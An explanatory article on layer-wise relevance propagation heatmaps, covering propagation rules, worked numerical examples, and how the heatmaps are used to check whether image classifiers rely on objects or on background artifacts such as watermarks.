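# Layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps as a test of whether image classifiers use objects or background artifacts

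## What does the check test, and why is accuracy not enough?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list ("boat", "horse", "car"). LRP divides the score for one class among the picture's pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, and a heatmap shows the relevance of all the pixels in colour. Since 2015 researchers have used these heatmaps to check whether a classifier recognises an object or something that tends to appear with it, such as the water under a boat or a photographer's watermark in the corner. The check is useful because a classifier can give right answers by relying on such cues, and its accuracy on test pictures often does not reveal this.

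### From pixels to a class score

Most of the classifiers in question are convolutional neural networks. Such a network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron passes on a single number, its activation. To compute that number, neuron *j* multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each neuron that feeds it by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_j$, and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual choice is the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

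$$a_j = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. In effect, the layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and records how well each patch matches it. A filter that responds to a slanted edge therefore responds to it anywhere in the picture. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled pictures until the right class tends to get the highest score. Each label applies to a whole picture, so the training procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture the label refers to.

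The last layer produces one number per class, the class score. Many networks then apply softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. Scores of 4 for boat, 1 for car and 0 for horse become roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the car score drops to −2, the softmax value for boat rises to 0.98, although the boat score has not changed. LRP therefore usually starts from the score before softmax, which the other classes' scores do not affect.

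Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method. It is an attribution method (any method that gives each input feature a number for its part in a model's output), and it works by passing the class score backwards through the trained network, layer by layer, until every pixel holds a share. For a picture *x* with class score *f(x)*, the aim is

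$$f(x) \approx \sum_p R_p$$

where $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel *p*. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Several propagation rules, the formulas for dividing a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, meet the method's requirements, and they can give different heatmaps for the same score. LRP needs no retraining and no pictures in which someone has outlined the objects, so a researcher can apply it to a classifier that is already finished.

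### Boats on water

Suppose that every boat in a collection of photographs floats on water, and that no other picture in the collection contains water. A network trained on these pictures could learn to detect hulls and masts, or it could learn to detect water. Both rules give the right answer on every training picture. Developers normally hold back a random part of the collection as a test set, but both rules are right there too, because boats and water also appear only together in the test pictures. A bigger test set from the same source would not help. Accuracy can distinguish the two rules only on pictures where they give different answers, such as a boat on a trailer or an empty lake, and this collection has none.

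In real image collections, some objects appear without their usual background, but accuracy may still not show which of the two a classifier uses. If five boats in a hundred are ashore, a classifier that relies on water misses those five. A classifier that relies on hulls and misses five half-hidden boats has the same accuracy on boats.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit all of these pictures: classify by shape, which was the intended rule, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when stars and moons appeared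 in other places.

When training and test pictures share a coincidence, the worse model can also score higher. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. Some were trained with a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures (the 80/20 networks), and others with the watermark on half of each (the 50/50 networks). The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On test pictures with the 80/20 pattern, the 80/20 networks scored 0.92 and the 50/50 networks 0.89, so anyone choosing by that test would have picked the 80/20 networks. When the watermark was spread evenly over the test pictures, the 80/20 networks dropped to 0.79 while the 50/50 networks stayed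 at 0.89. Developers face the same problem when they tune and select models on validation data, which often contain the same coincidences as the training set, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

A test set can show whether a classifier relies on an artifact if it breaks the coincidence between artifact and class, but its makers must first know about the coincidence. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, knew because they had planted it themselves. They added a mark to every training image of the handwritten digit 6, then judged their models on test images where the mark was spread evenly over all the digits. Nobody has a list of such coincidences for photographs collected from the web. According to Samek and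 Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers and participants of PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark of photographs in 20 classes, went years without noticing the copyright tags on many of its horse pictures. A heatmap can draw attention to a suspicious region that nobody had thought to test.

The boat example comes from PASCAL VOC. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the small patches of a picture in one long list of statistics and scores that list. On sheep the network was far ahead, with an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks pictures of the class above the rest) of 74 per cent against 50. On boats the scores were much closer, at 77 and 71 per cent, but the LRP heatmaps were quite different. Most of the relevance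 lay on the boat for the network and on the water below for the Fisher vector model. Bach and colleagues called test error "a superficial predictor of model quality" in this case and concluded that the Fisher vector model would probably do much worse on boats out of the water. That prediction is plausible, but it is based on the heatmaps, not on a test with boats ashore.

### Artifacts, context and Clever Hans predictors

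A classifier can be distracted by artifacts or by context. An artifact is an image feature that has no real connection to the class but may correlate with the label, such as a watermark, a copyright tag, or the padding that software adds to make a photograph square. Context is the real surroundings that often accompany an object, such as water around a boat or rails under a train.

Reliance on an artifact is nearly always a fault, because the correlation is an accident of how someone collected or processed the pictures. Reliance on context is harder to judge. People use context too, though Geirhos and colleagues note that human recognition suffers much less when the usual surroundings are missing. A program that sorts holiday photographs may lose little by treating water as evidence of a boat, but a program that counts boats in a repair yard would be useless if it did the same. A heatmap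 cannot show which use the developer intends.

A Clever Hans predictor is a model that gives right answers by using a feature that happens to correlate with the label. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to read and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reported that in tests with number cards, 98 per cent of the horse's answers were correct when the questioner knew the number, and 8 per cent when nobody present did. He traced the success to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The term covers context as well as artifacts. Samek and Müller count a model that recognises boats by water as an example, since it will fail on a boat on a trailer.

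### Relevance, informativeness and reliance

Someone who looks at the Fisher vector heatmap and concludes that the model recognises boats by water has run together three separate claims.

- Relevance: the heatmap assigns a large share of the class score to the water. Running LRP on the picture is enough to establish this.
- Informativeness: water is statistically associated with the label "boat" in the data. One can establish this by counting pictures, without any model at all.
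- Reliance: the model's score or decision changes when someone removes, adds or replaces the water. Establishing this takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the picture or the model, followed by a second look at the output.

Researchers can test whether a classifier needs part of an image without using a heatmap, by covering that part and checking whether performance drops. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on clinical speech data, cites a chest X-ray study by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs and found that certain models still classified COVID-19 as well as before, so their performance did not require the lungs.

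A feature can be informative without the model relying on it. In the star-and-moon pictures, position predicts the label perfectly. The network that relied on position was fully connected, so every neuron in one layer fed every neuron in the next, with a separate weight for each connection. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from taking that shortcut, even though position would have been just as informative because the data would have been the same.

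A model can also rely on a feature that, by itself, carries no information about the class. Let one measurement be $x_1 = s + n$, where *s* is a signal that depends on the class and *n* is noise unrelated to it, and let a second measurement be $x_2 = n$. The second measurement alone is useless for guessing the class, but the best model computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so its output changes whenever $x_2$ changes. A feature that is unrelated to the label but that the model uses to cancel noise in other features is called a suppressor. Clark and colleagues suggest that a watermark lying across an animal could be a suppressor even if it appears equally often on cats and dogs, because a good model may have to subtract the watermark to recover the fur beneath.

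A heatmap shows relevance, from which researchers infer reliance. Relevance does not guarantee reliance, because it only divides up the classifier's score for one image. Reliance concerns what the score would be if the image were different. Researchers disagree about how safe the inference is. Schnake and colleagues describe the detection of shortcuts by attribution methods as well established, and regard removing the shortcuts as the open problem. Clark and colleagues question whether these methods do detect shortcuts, and argue that earlier successes need re-examination because the highlighted features may simply have been visually striking.

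### One prediction or the whole model

An LRP heatmap explains one class score for one picture, but a conclusion about a classifier, such as "this model recognises boats by water", covers all the pictures it might receive. Generalising from one picture is a small step for a linear model, because each feature has the same weight in every case, but in a deep network the features that matter can change from picture to picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that for ships, the wheelhouse carries the most relevance in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others. Averaging the heatmaps produces a single summary for the class, but for ships it mostly shows that the relevant region is the centre of the frame.

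Reliance on artifacts also varies from image to image. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiling faces in pictures that all carried a watermark, usually bolder on the smiling ones. For some smiling faces, the bold watermark dominated the heatmap and the mouth contributed little. For one unsmiling face, the mouth contributed to the correct class and a bold watermark counted against it. Someone who saw only one of these heatmaps would judge the model differently depending on which one they saw.

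Explanations of a whole model look for patterns across many inputs, for instance by sorting thousands of heatmaps into groups. A single heatmap can still raise the suspicion that a model relies on an artifact, as Samek and Müller note for the copyright tag. Ruling out that reliance takes far more heatmaps, because a picture without the artifact cannot show how the model responds to it. If one boat photograph in a hundred carries a watermark, someone who inspects fifty random heatmaps has about a 60 per cent chance of missing it.

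## How does LRP turn a class score into a heatmap?

LRP can use any of several propagation rules to pass the class score back to the pixels. The choice of rule matters a good deal when testing whether a model uses the object or an artifact. In the small network below, one common rule assigns the whole score to the artifact, and another assigns three fifths of the score to it.

### The forward and backward passes

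The network has two inputs. Let $x_1 = 1$ be the strength of an artifact, say a watermark, and $x_2 = 2$ the strength of the object. Two hidden neurons feed one output, and there are no biases:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$$
$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1$$
$$f = h_1 + 2h_2 = 5$$

Both features raise $h_1$. The artifact also raises $h_2$, which the object lowers.

The forward pass computes and stores these activations. The user then picks the score to explain. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues start from the pre-softmax score of the predicted class, but they note that another starting point can be useful when the prediction is wrong. For example, starting from the true class shows which pixels supported that class. The chosen output neuron receives relevance equal to its score, here 5, and every other output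 neuron receives zero.

The backward pass then goes down one layer at a time. Under the basic rule (also known as LRP-0 or the z-rule), each input to a neuron gets a share of that neuron's relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the neuron's total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and the outer sum adds up the relevance *i* receives from all the neurons it feeds. In the example, $h_1$ contributed 3 to the output and $h_2$ contributed 2, so their relevances are 3 and 2. The total of 3 in $h_1$ is 1 from the artifact plus 2 from the object, and its relevance splits the same way. The total of 1 in $h_2$ is +2 from the artifact and −1 from the object, so its relevance of 2 splits proportionally into 4 for the artifact and −2 for the object. The artifact therefore gets 1 + 4 = 5 and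 the object gets 2 − 2 = 0.

A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and LRP gives each value its own relevance. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) add up the three relevances because they want to know about pixels, not colours. A pixel with relevances of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 therefore appears in the heatmap as 0.4. LRP takes about as long as one backward pass, and according to Samek and colleagues a graphics processor can produce hundreds of heatmaps a second.

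### What conservation leaves open

The fractions in the basic rule add up to 1 for every neuron, so no relevance appears or disappears on the way down:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

This requirement is called conservation. In the example, the relevance in every layer totals 5 (5, then 3 + 2, then 5 + 0). Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints like this one rather than by a single algorithm, so several rules qualify. Montavon and colleagues give two absurd cases, one that spreads the score evenly over all the pixels and one that puts all of it on the first pixel. In both cases the relevance adds up to the score for every picture, so conservation is not evidence that a heatmap puts relevance in the right place.

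In practice, conservation is usually only approximate because of biases. If the bias $b_j$ counts towards the neuron's total $z_j$, the inputs together receive $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$. For example, if the inputs add up to 4, they receive four fifths of the neuron's relevance when the bias is 1, and four thirds when it is −1.

### The propagation rules

The basic rule can produce shares that equal or exceed, in magnitude, the relevance they divide, as it does in $h_2$ (4 and −2). If the contributions were 10 and −9.9, the total would be 0.1 and the shares would be 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. A deep network contains many such near-cancellations, which produce a speckled heatmap where neighbouring pixels have large relevances of opposite sign.

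The **epsilon rule** adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The constant ε absorbs relevance, and it absorbs the largest share where the total is small. With ε = 1 in the hidden layer of the example, $h_1$ loses a quarter of its relevance and $h_2$ loses half. The artifact ends up with 2.75 and the object with 0.5, and the remaining 1.75 is absorbed. Negative evidence keeps its sign. How much noise the rule removes depends on the size of ε. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of an LRP software package, gives a default of one millionth, which prevents division by zero but would leave the 100 and −99 practically unchanged.

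The **alpha-beta rule** divides positive and negative contributions separately. With $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and with + and − marking the positive and negative parts,

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

Bach and colleagues wrote the same rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, so β has the opposite sign in their paper and in some later ones. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions. All the relevance of $h_2$ then goes to the artifact, and the final relevance is 3 for the artifact and 2 for the object.

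Setting α = 2 and β = 1 restores negative evidence but fixes its share. The inputs with positive contributions together receive twice the neuron's relevance, and those with negative contributions together receive minus one times it, regardless of how strong the negative contributions are. The formula also needs both kinds of input. No input contributes negatively to $h_1$, so its second fraction is 0/0, and a program that sets this fraction to zero passes down 6 units of relevance instead of 3.

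Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, offer a middle course, the **gamma rule**, which favours positive weights without discarding negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

With γ = 1, positive weights count double. The contributions to $h_2$ become 4 and −1, so the artifact gets 4/3 of $h_2$'s relevance and the object gets −1/3. Adding the shares from $h_1$ gives totals of about 3.67 for the artifact and 1.33 for the object. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rule treats positive and negative contributions alike at γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows without limit. Raising γ from 0 therefore moves the example from (5, 0) toward (3, 2).

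*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) classifies these rules by whether they conserve relevance. The gamma rule does, and so does the alpha-beta rule when β = α − 1. Otherwise, the alpha-beta rule multiplies the total relevance by a constant. The epsilon rule neither conserves the total nor scales it by a constant, because the amount it absorbs varies from neuron to neuron.

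The **flat rule** gives every input of a neuron the same share, whatever its activation or weight. The artifact and the object get 2.5 each. Even an input with a weight of zero would get this share. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises the broader problem that, under certain LRP rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. The flat rule is more useful in a convolutional layer, where a neuron receives input from only a small patch. There it marks the patch without distinguishing which details inside it mattered.

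The **w-squared rule** divides relevance by the squares of the weights and ignores the activations:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{q_j}\, R_j, \qquad \text{where } q_j \text{ is the sum of the squared weights into neuron } j$$

In the example, the rule gives about 3.38 and 1.62. An input that lowered the neuron's activation also receives a positive share, so the shares don't distinguish evidence for from evidence against. The rule is meant for the first layer, where the inputs can be any real numbers.

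Pixel values lie between a minimum $l_i$ and a maximum $h_i$. For pixels, Montavon and colleagues derive the **box rule**, which replaces $x_i w_{ij}$ in the basic rule with $x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$. It measures a pixel's contribution relative to whichever extreme would lower the neuron's weighted sum most. The basic rule always gives zero relevance to an input of exactly zero, so if the software codes black as zero, black padding cannot show up in a basic-rule heatmap, even if the classifier depends on it.

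### Object or artifact?

The table shows the results of applying different rules to the hidden neurons. Every row uses the basic rule to divide the output neuron's relevance.

| Rule for the hidden neurons | Artifact | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| w-squared | 3.38 | 1.62 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
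| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

On its own, the basic-rule result suggests that the network uses the artifact and not the object, while the positive-only result suggests that it uses both. We can check what the network does by deleting each input in turn. Deleting the artifact ($x_1 = 0$) gives $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$, and the output falls from 5 to 2. Deleting the object ($x_2 = 0$) gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$, and the output stays at 5.

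Deleting the object alone leaves the score at 5, which matches the basic rule's relevance of 0 for the object. But the basic rule gives the artifact 5, and deleting the artifact alone lowers the score by only 3, because the object then supports the remaining 2. Deleting the artifact first and then the object lowers the score by 3 and then by 2, which matches the positive-only rule. Deleting the object first lowers it by 0 and then by 5, which matches the basic rule. These exact matches are a coincidence of the numbers in this example, but the two features do interact in $h_2$, and when features interact there may be no single correct way to divide the score between them.

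The basic rule also has a simpler description. The gradient of the output says how fast it rises as each input rises. Here it is 1 + 2·2 = 5 for the artifact and 1 + 2·(−0.5) = 0 for the object. Multiplying by the inputs gives 5·1 = 5 and 0·2 = 0, exactly the relevances. This is no coincidence. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron *j* is its activation times the output's gradient, $R_j = a_j g_j$. For an active ReLU neuron, $a_j$ equals the denominator in the basic rule, so the two cancel and leave

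$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j$$

By the chain rule, the sum is the gradient for neuron *i*, and the same argument applies to the next layer down. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the basic rule as identical to gradient times input in ReLU networks.

A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the example, it stays the same only while $h_2$ is active, which requires $x_2$ to be less than four times $x_1$. Deleting the artifact crosses that boundary, so the output falls by 3 and not by 5. In deep networks, these boundaries lie close together, and the gradient can change erratically between almost identical pictures. This effect, called gradient shattering, is the main reason basic-rule heatmaps of deep networks look noisy.

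### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed a few months later, was an attempt to derive them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point from its value and gradient there. If the reference point $\tilde{x}$ is a root, meaning that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, then

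$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(\tilde{x}) \cdot (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of one pixel. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred out, since the two pictures then differ only in the building and only the building can receive relevance.

Such roots are hard to find for a whole network. Bach and colleagues note that a search near the original image can end at one that people can't distinguish from it, and the difference between the two then explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a positive constant, $R_j \approx a_j c_j$. Where the ReLU is active, this is a linear function of the layer below, so the expansion is exact. The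 choice of root determines the propagation rule.

The relevance of $h_2$ in the example is $2h_2 = 4x_1 - x_2$. The following roots all bring it to zero:

- At (0, 0), both features are absent. The artifact gets 4·(1 − 0) = 4 and the object −1·(2 − 0) = −2, as under the basic rule.
- At (0.5, 2), the object is intact and the artifact is at half strength. The artifact gets 4·(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the object gets nothing, as under the positive-only rule.
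- At about (0.53, 2.12), the root nearest to the actual input, the artifact gets 1.88 and the object 0.12, as under the w-squared rule.

On this view, each rule compares the picture with a different alternative. This helps explain why the rules disagree, but someone still has to decide which alternative is right.

Montavon and colleagues choose a propagation rule by the range of values that the inputs can take. They use the box rule for pixels, the w-squared rule for unrestricted inputs, and the positive-only rule for ReLU activations, which are never negative. They tested this approach on a network with one hidden layer that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The w-squared and box rules both produced blurred heatmaps, but the box rule's were complete and well aligned with the digit, while the w-squared rule's were not quite aligned. A single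 Taylor expansion of the whole network, around the nearest root, lost a large part of the relevance.

*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) disputes choosing the root by the range of allowed input values. It argues that the root should instead depend on how the data were generated, because the range does not show which direction in the inputs carries the signal and which carries the distracting noise.

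Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, go further and argue that the theory cannot justify any particular rule. Their argument has two branches, depending on how the roots behave when the input to a layer changes slightly. If the roots stay put, the whole layer-by-layer construction reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

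where ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. This is a close relative of gradient times input, the method whose noise deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to overcome. If the roots move with the input, as the positive-only root does (in general it is $(x_2/4,\ x_2)$), the result also depends on how fast they move. The theory places no restriction on that, so a suitable choice of roots can produce any heatmap at all.

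Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the roots used to derive the usual rules satisfy the theory's assumptions. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is valid only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons and computed roots for 1,000 random inputs. No rule kept all its roots in the same region as the input. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85 per cent gave exactly the same network output as the input, so those roots could not explain that output.

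The network was untrained, with random weights, so the percentages are weak evidence about real classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf reply that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee, and that deeper networks have many more regions that a root could fall into. Samek and colleagues defend the assumption of a constant $c_j$ by arguing that two nested sums dilute its dependence on any one activation. That may make the approximation tolerable, but it doesn't address the complaint about the choice of root. In the two-input example, the constant is exactly 2 and every expansion is exact, yet the rules give answers as different as (5, 0) and (3, 2). Deep Taylor decomposition can show what comparison a rule makes, but support for a particular heatmap has to come from experiments on the model.

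### Pooling and batch normalisation

Convolutional networks also contain layers that are not weighted sums followed by a ReLU. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small patch. LRP usually handles this with a winner-take-all rule, which gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

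Batch normalisation is more troublesome. It subtracts a running mean μ from a neuron's total, divides by a running standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift *t*. After training all of these numbers are fixed, so the layer can merge with the convolution before it. If *s* is the learned scale divided by the standard deviation, the merged layer has

$$w_{\text{new}} = s\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = s\,(b - \mu) + t$$

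Pahde and colleagues call such restructuring canonization. It doesn't change the network's output for any picture, but it can change the heatmap. This is because LRP follows the network's internal steps, and two networks can compute the same function by different steps.

The change can reverse which region receives more relevance, even when the picture, the rule and the function stay the same. Suppose that $h_2$ in the example consists of a layer computing $-2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and a batch normalisation that multiplies the result by −1. The network's output is the same as before for every input. If LRP passes relevance straight through the normalisation and then applies the positive-only rule, the object has the only positive weight and receives all the relevance of $h_2$. The artifact then gets 1 and the object gets 4. After merging, the artifact gets 3 and the object gets 2 again.

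Merging is straightforward when normalisation directly follows a convolution, as in the common VGG and ResNet designs. In DenseNets, a ReLU comes between the normalisation and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues first swap the ReLU and the normalisation, using a ReLU with a shifted threshold, and then merge. They found that canonization was generally beneficial for the architectures they tested, but how much it helped depended on which quality of the heatmap they measured.

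### Choosing rules in practice

Early applications used one rule throughout the network, but practitioners now usually apply a composite, with different rules at different depths. In the fully connected layers near the output, they use the basic or epsilon rule. These layers combine evidence for and against the class, and there are too few of them for noise to build up. In the convolutional layers below, they use the gamma or alpha-beta rule. After many stacked layers it is hard to tell whether a single pixel raised or lowered the class score, and favoring positive contributions gives a more stable heatmap. In the first layer, they use the box, w-squared or flat rule because pixel values, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative after the usual preprocessing.

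Samek and colleagues suggest first trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, because the rule has no parameter to set. But with this rule, the heatmap may hardly change when one explains the score for a different class.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared these options by measuring the share of positive relevance inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. They used a 13-layer network on PASCAL VOC and a 21-layer one (VGG-16) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the average share for objects whose box covers at most a quarter of the picture. The composite in the table uses the basic or epsilon rule near the output and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers.

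| Rules | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Basic throughout | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Positive-only throughout | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The composite performed best on both datasets. The ranking of the two single rules reversed between datasets, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute partly to network depth, because gradient shattering harms the basic rule more in the deeper network. The positive-only rule tends to mark every object in view, and PASCAL VOC images often contain several classes. Applying the flat rule to more of the lower layers made the heatmaps coarser, so they showed the general area of a cat instead of the pattern of its fur.

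Relevance inside the box indicates a good rule only if the classifier uses the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether it does by covering either the object or everything else with average colours. Covering the object lowered the class score more, most clearly for small objects. This supports that assumption on average, but they concede that both datasets contain contextual biases. Someone looking for artifacts who tunes the rules until relevance falls on objects may therefore choose settings that understate the background's relevance in the images where the classifier relies on it.

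There are many possible settings, because γ alone can take a different value in every layer. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main problem with the modified rules is that users must adjust such parameters, or mix rules, to suit the dataset. Pahde and colleagues address this with a systematic search that scores each setting on several criteria, including whether the heatmap identifies features that the model uses, how stable it is under small changes to the picture, and how well it locates the object. They acknowledge that these measures partly conflict, so the best setting depends on which measure the user cares about. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the search with an evolutionary algorithm, but the user must still choose what to optimize.

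Sixt and Landgraf object that the choice of rules is sometimes left to taste. They quote advice from the 2019 overview that introduced the gamma rule: "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". An understandable heatmap is useful for communication, but a user checking for artifacts may find a heatmap understandable because it lies on the object. It is therefore safer to choose the rules before looking at the suspect images.

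### Residual networks and vision transformers

Many image classifiers since the mid-2010s are residual networks (ResNets), in which a skip connection carries a layer's input around a block of further layers and adds it to the block's output. On the way back, LRP has to divide relevance between the two routes. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compare an equal split with a split in proportion to the absolute values that the two routes delivered:

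$$R_{\text{skip}} = \frac{|h_{\text{skip}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}| + |h_{\text{block}}|}\,R, \qquad R_{\text{block}} = \frac{|h_{\text{block}}|}{|h_{\text{skip}}| + |h_{\text{block}}|}\,R$$

Both versions conserve relevance, and Otsuki and colleagues adopted the proportional one after preliminary experiments. However, the proportional version can make a block that worked against a neuron appear to support it. If the skip connection delivers 3 and the block delivers −1, their sum is 2. The basic rule would divide a relevance of 2 into 3 for the skip connection and −1 for the block, while the proportional rule would divide it into 1.5 and 0.5.

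On ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs, the method scored better than the alternatives on a measure that adds and removes the highlighted pixels. Otsuki and colleagues found that the raw relevance concentrated too heavily on irrelevant regions, so for the published heatmaps they evened it out by sorting the values into eight levels. This may show a bird more clearly, but the raw values are also useful for finding artifacts, because a region that seems irrelevant to a person may be the one the classifier uses.

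Vision transformers split the image into patches and process them with attention, which computes, for each patch, a weighted average of information from all the patches. These weights depend on the image, so the network multiplies two quantities that both come from the input, whereas the rules above assume that one of them is a fixed weight.

Applying LRP to LSTMs, networks for text and other sequences, raises a similar problem because a "gate" between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal. Samek and colleagues describe three ways to divide the relevance between the gate and the signal: give it all to the signal, split it equally, or split it in proportion to the two values. If the gate is 0.9, the signal is 2 and the relevance is 1.8, the signal receives 1.8, 0.9 or about 1.24, respectively. In tests on standard LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal clearly worked best.

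If that solution were applied to attention, it would treat the attention weights as fixed. LRP would then assign an artifact no relevance for its effect on those weights. For example, a watermark might contribute nothing to the average itself but shift the weights towards another patch, so that removing it would change the score.

*AttnLRP* (2024) extends LRP to attention layers, on the view that attention weights alone are not enough to understand what a transformer does. Otsuki and colleagues point out that an earlier application of LRP to transformers ignored the skip connections.

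More recent work tries to avoid writing a new backward pass for every model design. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the computation graph, the record of operations that software such as PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients. Relevance travels back through this graph one operation at a time, so an addition is handled the same way in a ResNet as in a transformer. The method still needs a rule for each kind of operation, including the products inside attention.

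## How is a heatmap read for reliance on the background?

LRP gives each pixel a signed relevance score, which software then converts to a colour. Depending on the software's settings, the same scores can look concentrated on the object or scattered over the background. A reader therefore has to check those settings before judging from a heatmap whether the model uses the background.

### What the colours mean

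Heatmaps usually show positive relevance in red, negative relevance in blue, and zero in white or another neutral colour. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) uses this convention for networks that detect tumours in microscope images of tissue, so red pixels count towards "cancer" and blue pixels count against it.

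The colours show the sign of the relevance correctly only if the neutral colour sits at zero. *Visualizing Results*, part of the documentation for the LRP software package Zennit, gives an example with values from −0.5 to 1. Symmetric scaling stretches the colours from −1 to 1, so zero stays white. Asymmetric scaling stretches them from −0.5 to 1, which puts white at 0.25 and turns every pixel of zero relevance pale blue. The heatmap then looks mostly negative, though the relevance values are the same.

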